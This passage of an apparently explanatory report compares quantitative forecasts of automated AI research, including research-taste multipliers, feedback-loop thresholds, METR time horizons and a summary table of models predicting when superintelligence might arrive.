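The worked example shows why the effect is so large. If taste improved faster by the same ratio, 8/4.6, m would rise from 0.248 to 0.43. That would lower b from 1.2 to 0.83, so each doubling would take 17% less time than the last instead of 20% more.

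Jaffe and Sherburn call these results "naive extrapolations, not forecasts". They assume that the recent trend continues, that Kokotajlo's other parameters are right, and that the trend carries over from experiments on one GPU, with fast and reliable scoring, to research at an AI company. They also assume that the parts of taste TasteVal leaves out, such as deciding which problems are worth solving, improve just as quickly.

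The last assumption is the weakest, because choosing problems is the part of taste with the least feedback. Before GPT-5.2, the TasteVal multiplier doubled only every 15.7 points. If the choice of problems still improves at that rate, and overall taste is the equally weighted geometric mean of problem choice and experiment choice, taste would double about every 7.1 points. That is only slightly faster than Kokotajlo assumed, so most of the shift in the table would disappear.

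The measured trend could also be too low, because companies may not yet train directly for experimental taste, and taste may improve faster on large clusters than on a single GPU. The forecasts in the table predate the METR report, so the two lines of evidence separately moved the dates earlier.

### Do the feedback loops sustain themselves?

In their 2025 Forethought article, *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress on a fixed stock of hardware. The answer depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is greater than 1, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last. *AI 2027* used the same kind of parameter, with b = 2^(1/r − 1).

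The AI Futures Project prefers to model research taste because it expects taste to drive any runaway progress. But researchers have measured software efficiency for much longer than they have measured taste. In both approaches, the condition for runaway progress applies once AI can do all the research, so it doesn't determine how long agents will take to reach that point.

The threshold from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues in the previous section applies to today's mix of people and AI. Meeting it would require research productivity to double with every 4.5 points on Epoch AI's index, but they roughly estimate that it doubles about every 7.7 points. They counted only AI's effect on how much work each unit of inference compute can do, and left research taste for later.

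Jaffe and Sherburn added taste to this calculation. A doubling every 4.6 points makes experimental compute about 15% more productive per point (ln 2/4.6 = 0.151). If AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people, the loop sustains itself when the return to researcher quality exceeds about 0.21. Cunningham and colleagues put that return between 0.15 and 0.3, so most of their range is above this threshold.

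This holds only after the gap has closed. If a third of research spending still goes to people, the loop sustains itself only in the upper half of the range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. The calculation also assumes that Cunningham and colleagues did not already count better taste as part of researcher quality.

Naam is much more sceptical. He calculates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that it would have to be only 1.7 times stronger. His evidence includes OpenAI's report that its researchers used 124 times as many tokens each as in 2025 but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. The illustrative throughput formula also gives 1.6 if coding labour grows fourfold and compute stays fixed, so an increase this small is what one would expect when compute limits experiments.

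A count of experiments doesn't measure their size or value, though. Better research taste could double the pace of progress even if the number of experiments stayed the same. METR's later estimate for Anthropic suggests that progress can accelerate more than Naam's figures imply, although it concerns another company and measures something else.

Naam also objects to basing forecasts on METR's time horizon. Inside OpenAI, agents reached 80% success without human help only on research tasks of about 15 minutes, a sixteenth of the four hours he infers from benchmarks for a model of the same period. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* adds that this gap widened between June and October. Redwood Research, by contrast, estimated a twofold or threefold gap that did not seem to be growing quickly. The two comparisons use different success rates and different tasks, and Naam accepts that his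 is not like for like. If the gap is growing, extrapolating METR's trend will give dates that are too early, even for automated coding.

Naam thinks verification largely determines which skills AI will master. He expects superintelligence in fields such as formal mathematics and parts of coding, where machines can generate and check unlimited training data. He doubts that self-improvement will lead to general superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough. The other models do not explicitly include verification, so how well a developer can score research changes their forecast dates only if the forecaster adjusts how fast research taste improves.

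| Forecast or model | Research taste | Compute for experiments | Verification | Time after automated coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* (April 2025) | Part of the guessed time between milestones | Not an input to the coding forecast | No separate term | Superintelligence in less than 1 year |
| AI Futures Project (December 2025) | Multiplies the value of experiments and rises with capability | Limits the number of experiments | No separate term; Lifland adjusts for data by hand | Superintelligence within 1 year: 26%; within 3 years: 43% (Lifland's parameters) |
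| Lifland and colleagues (August 2026) | As in December | As in December, plus time for training runs | No separate term | About 1 year to a superhuman AI researcher (Kokotajlo's medians) |
| Lifland and colleagues (November 2026) | Extrapolated from faster recent progress | As in August, in the filtered model | Relies on an index of easily verified tasks | Superhuman AI researcher expected in 2027; no separate gap |
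| Jaffe and Sherburn | Doubles every 4.6 index points | As in the August model | Measured on tasks with quick scores | Superintelligence 1.6 years earlier than with Kokotajlo's parameters |
| Davidson and Eth | Part of overall research effort | Hardware fixed | No separate term | None estimated; assumes automated research |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Left for later work | A share of research spending | No separate term | None estimated; gives a threshold |
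| Naam | People still set the direction | More AI output brings few extra experiments | Determines where he expects superintelligence | No date |
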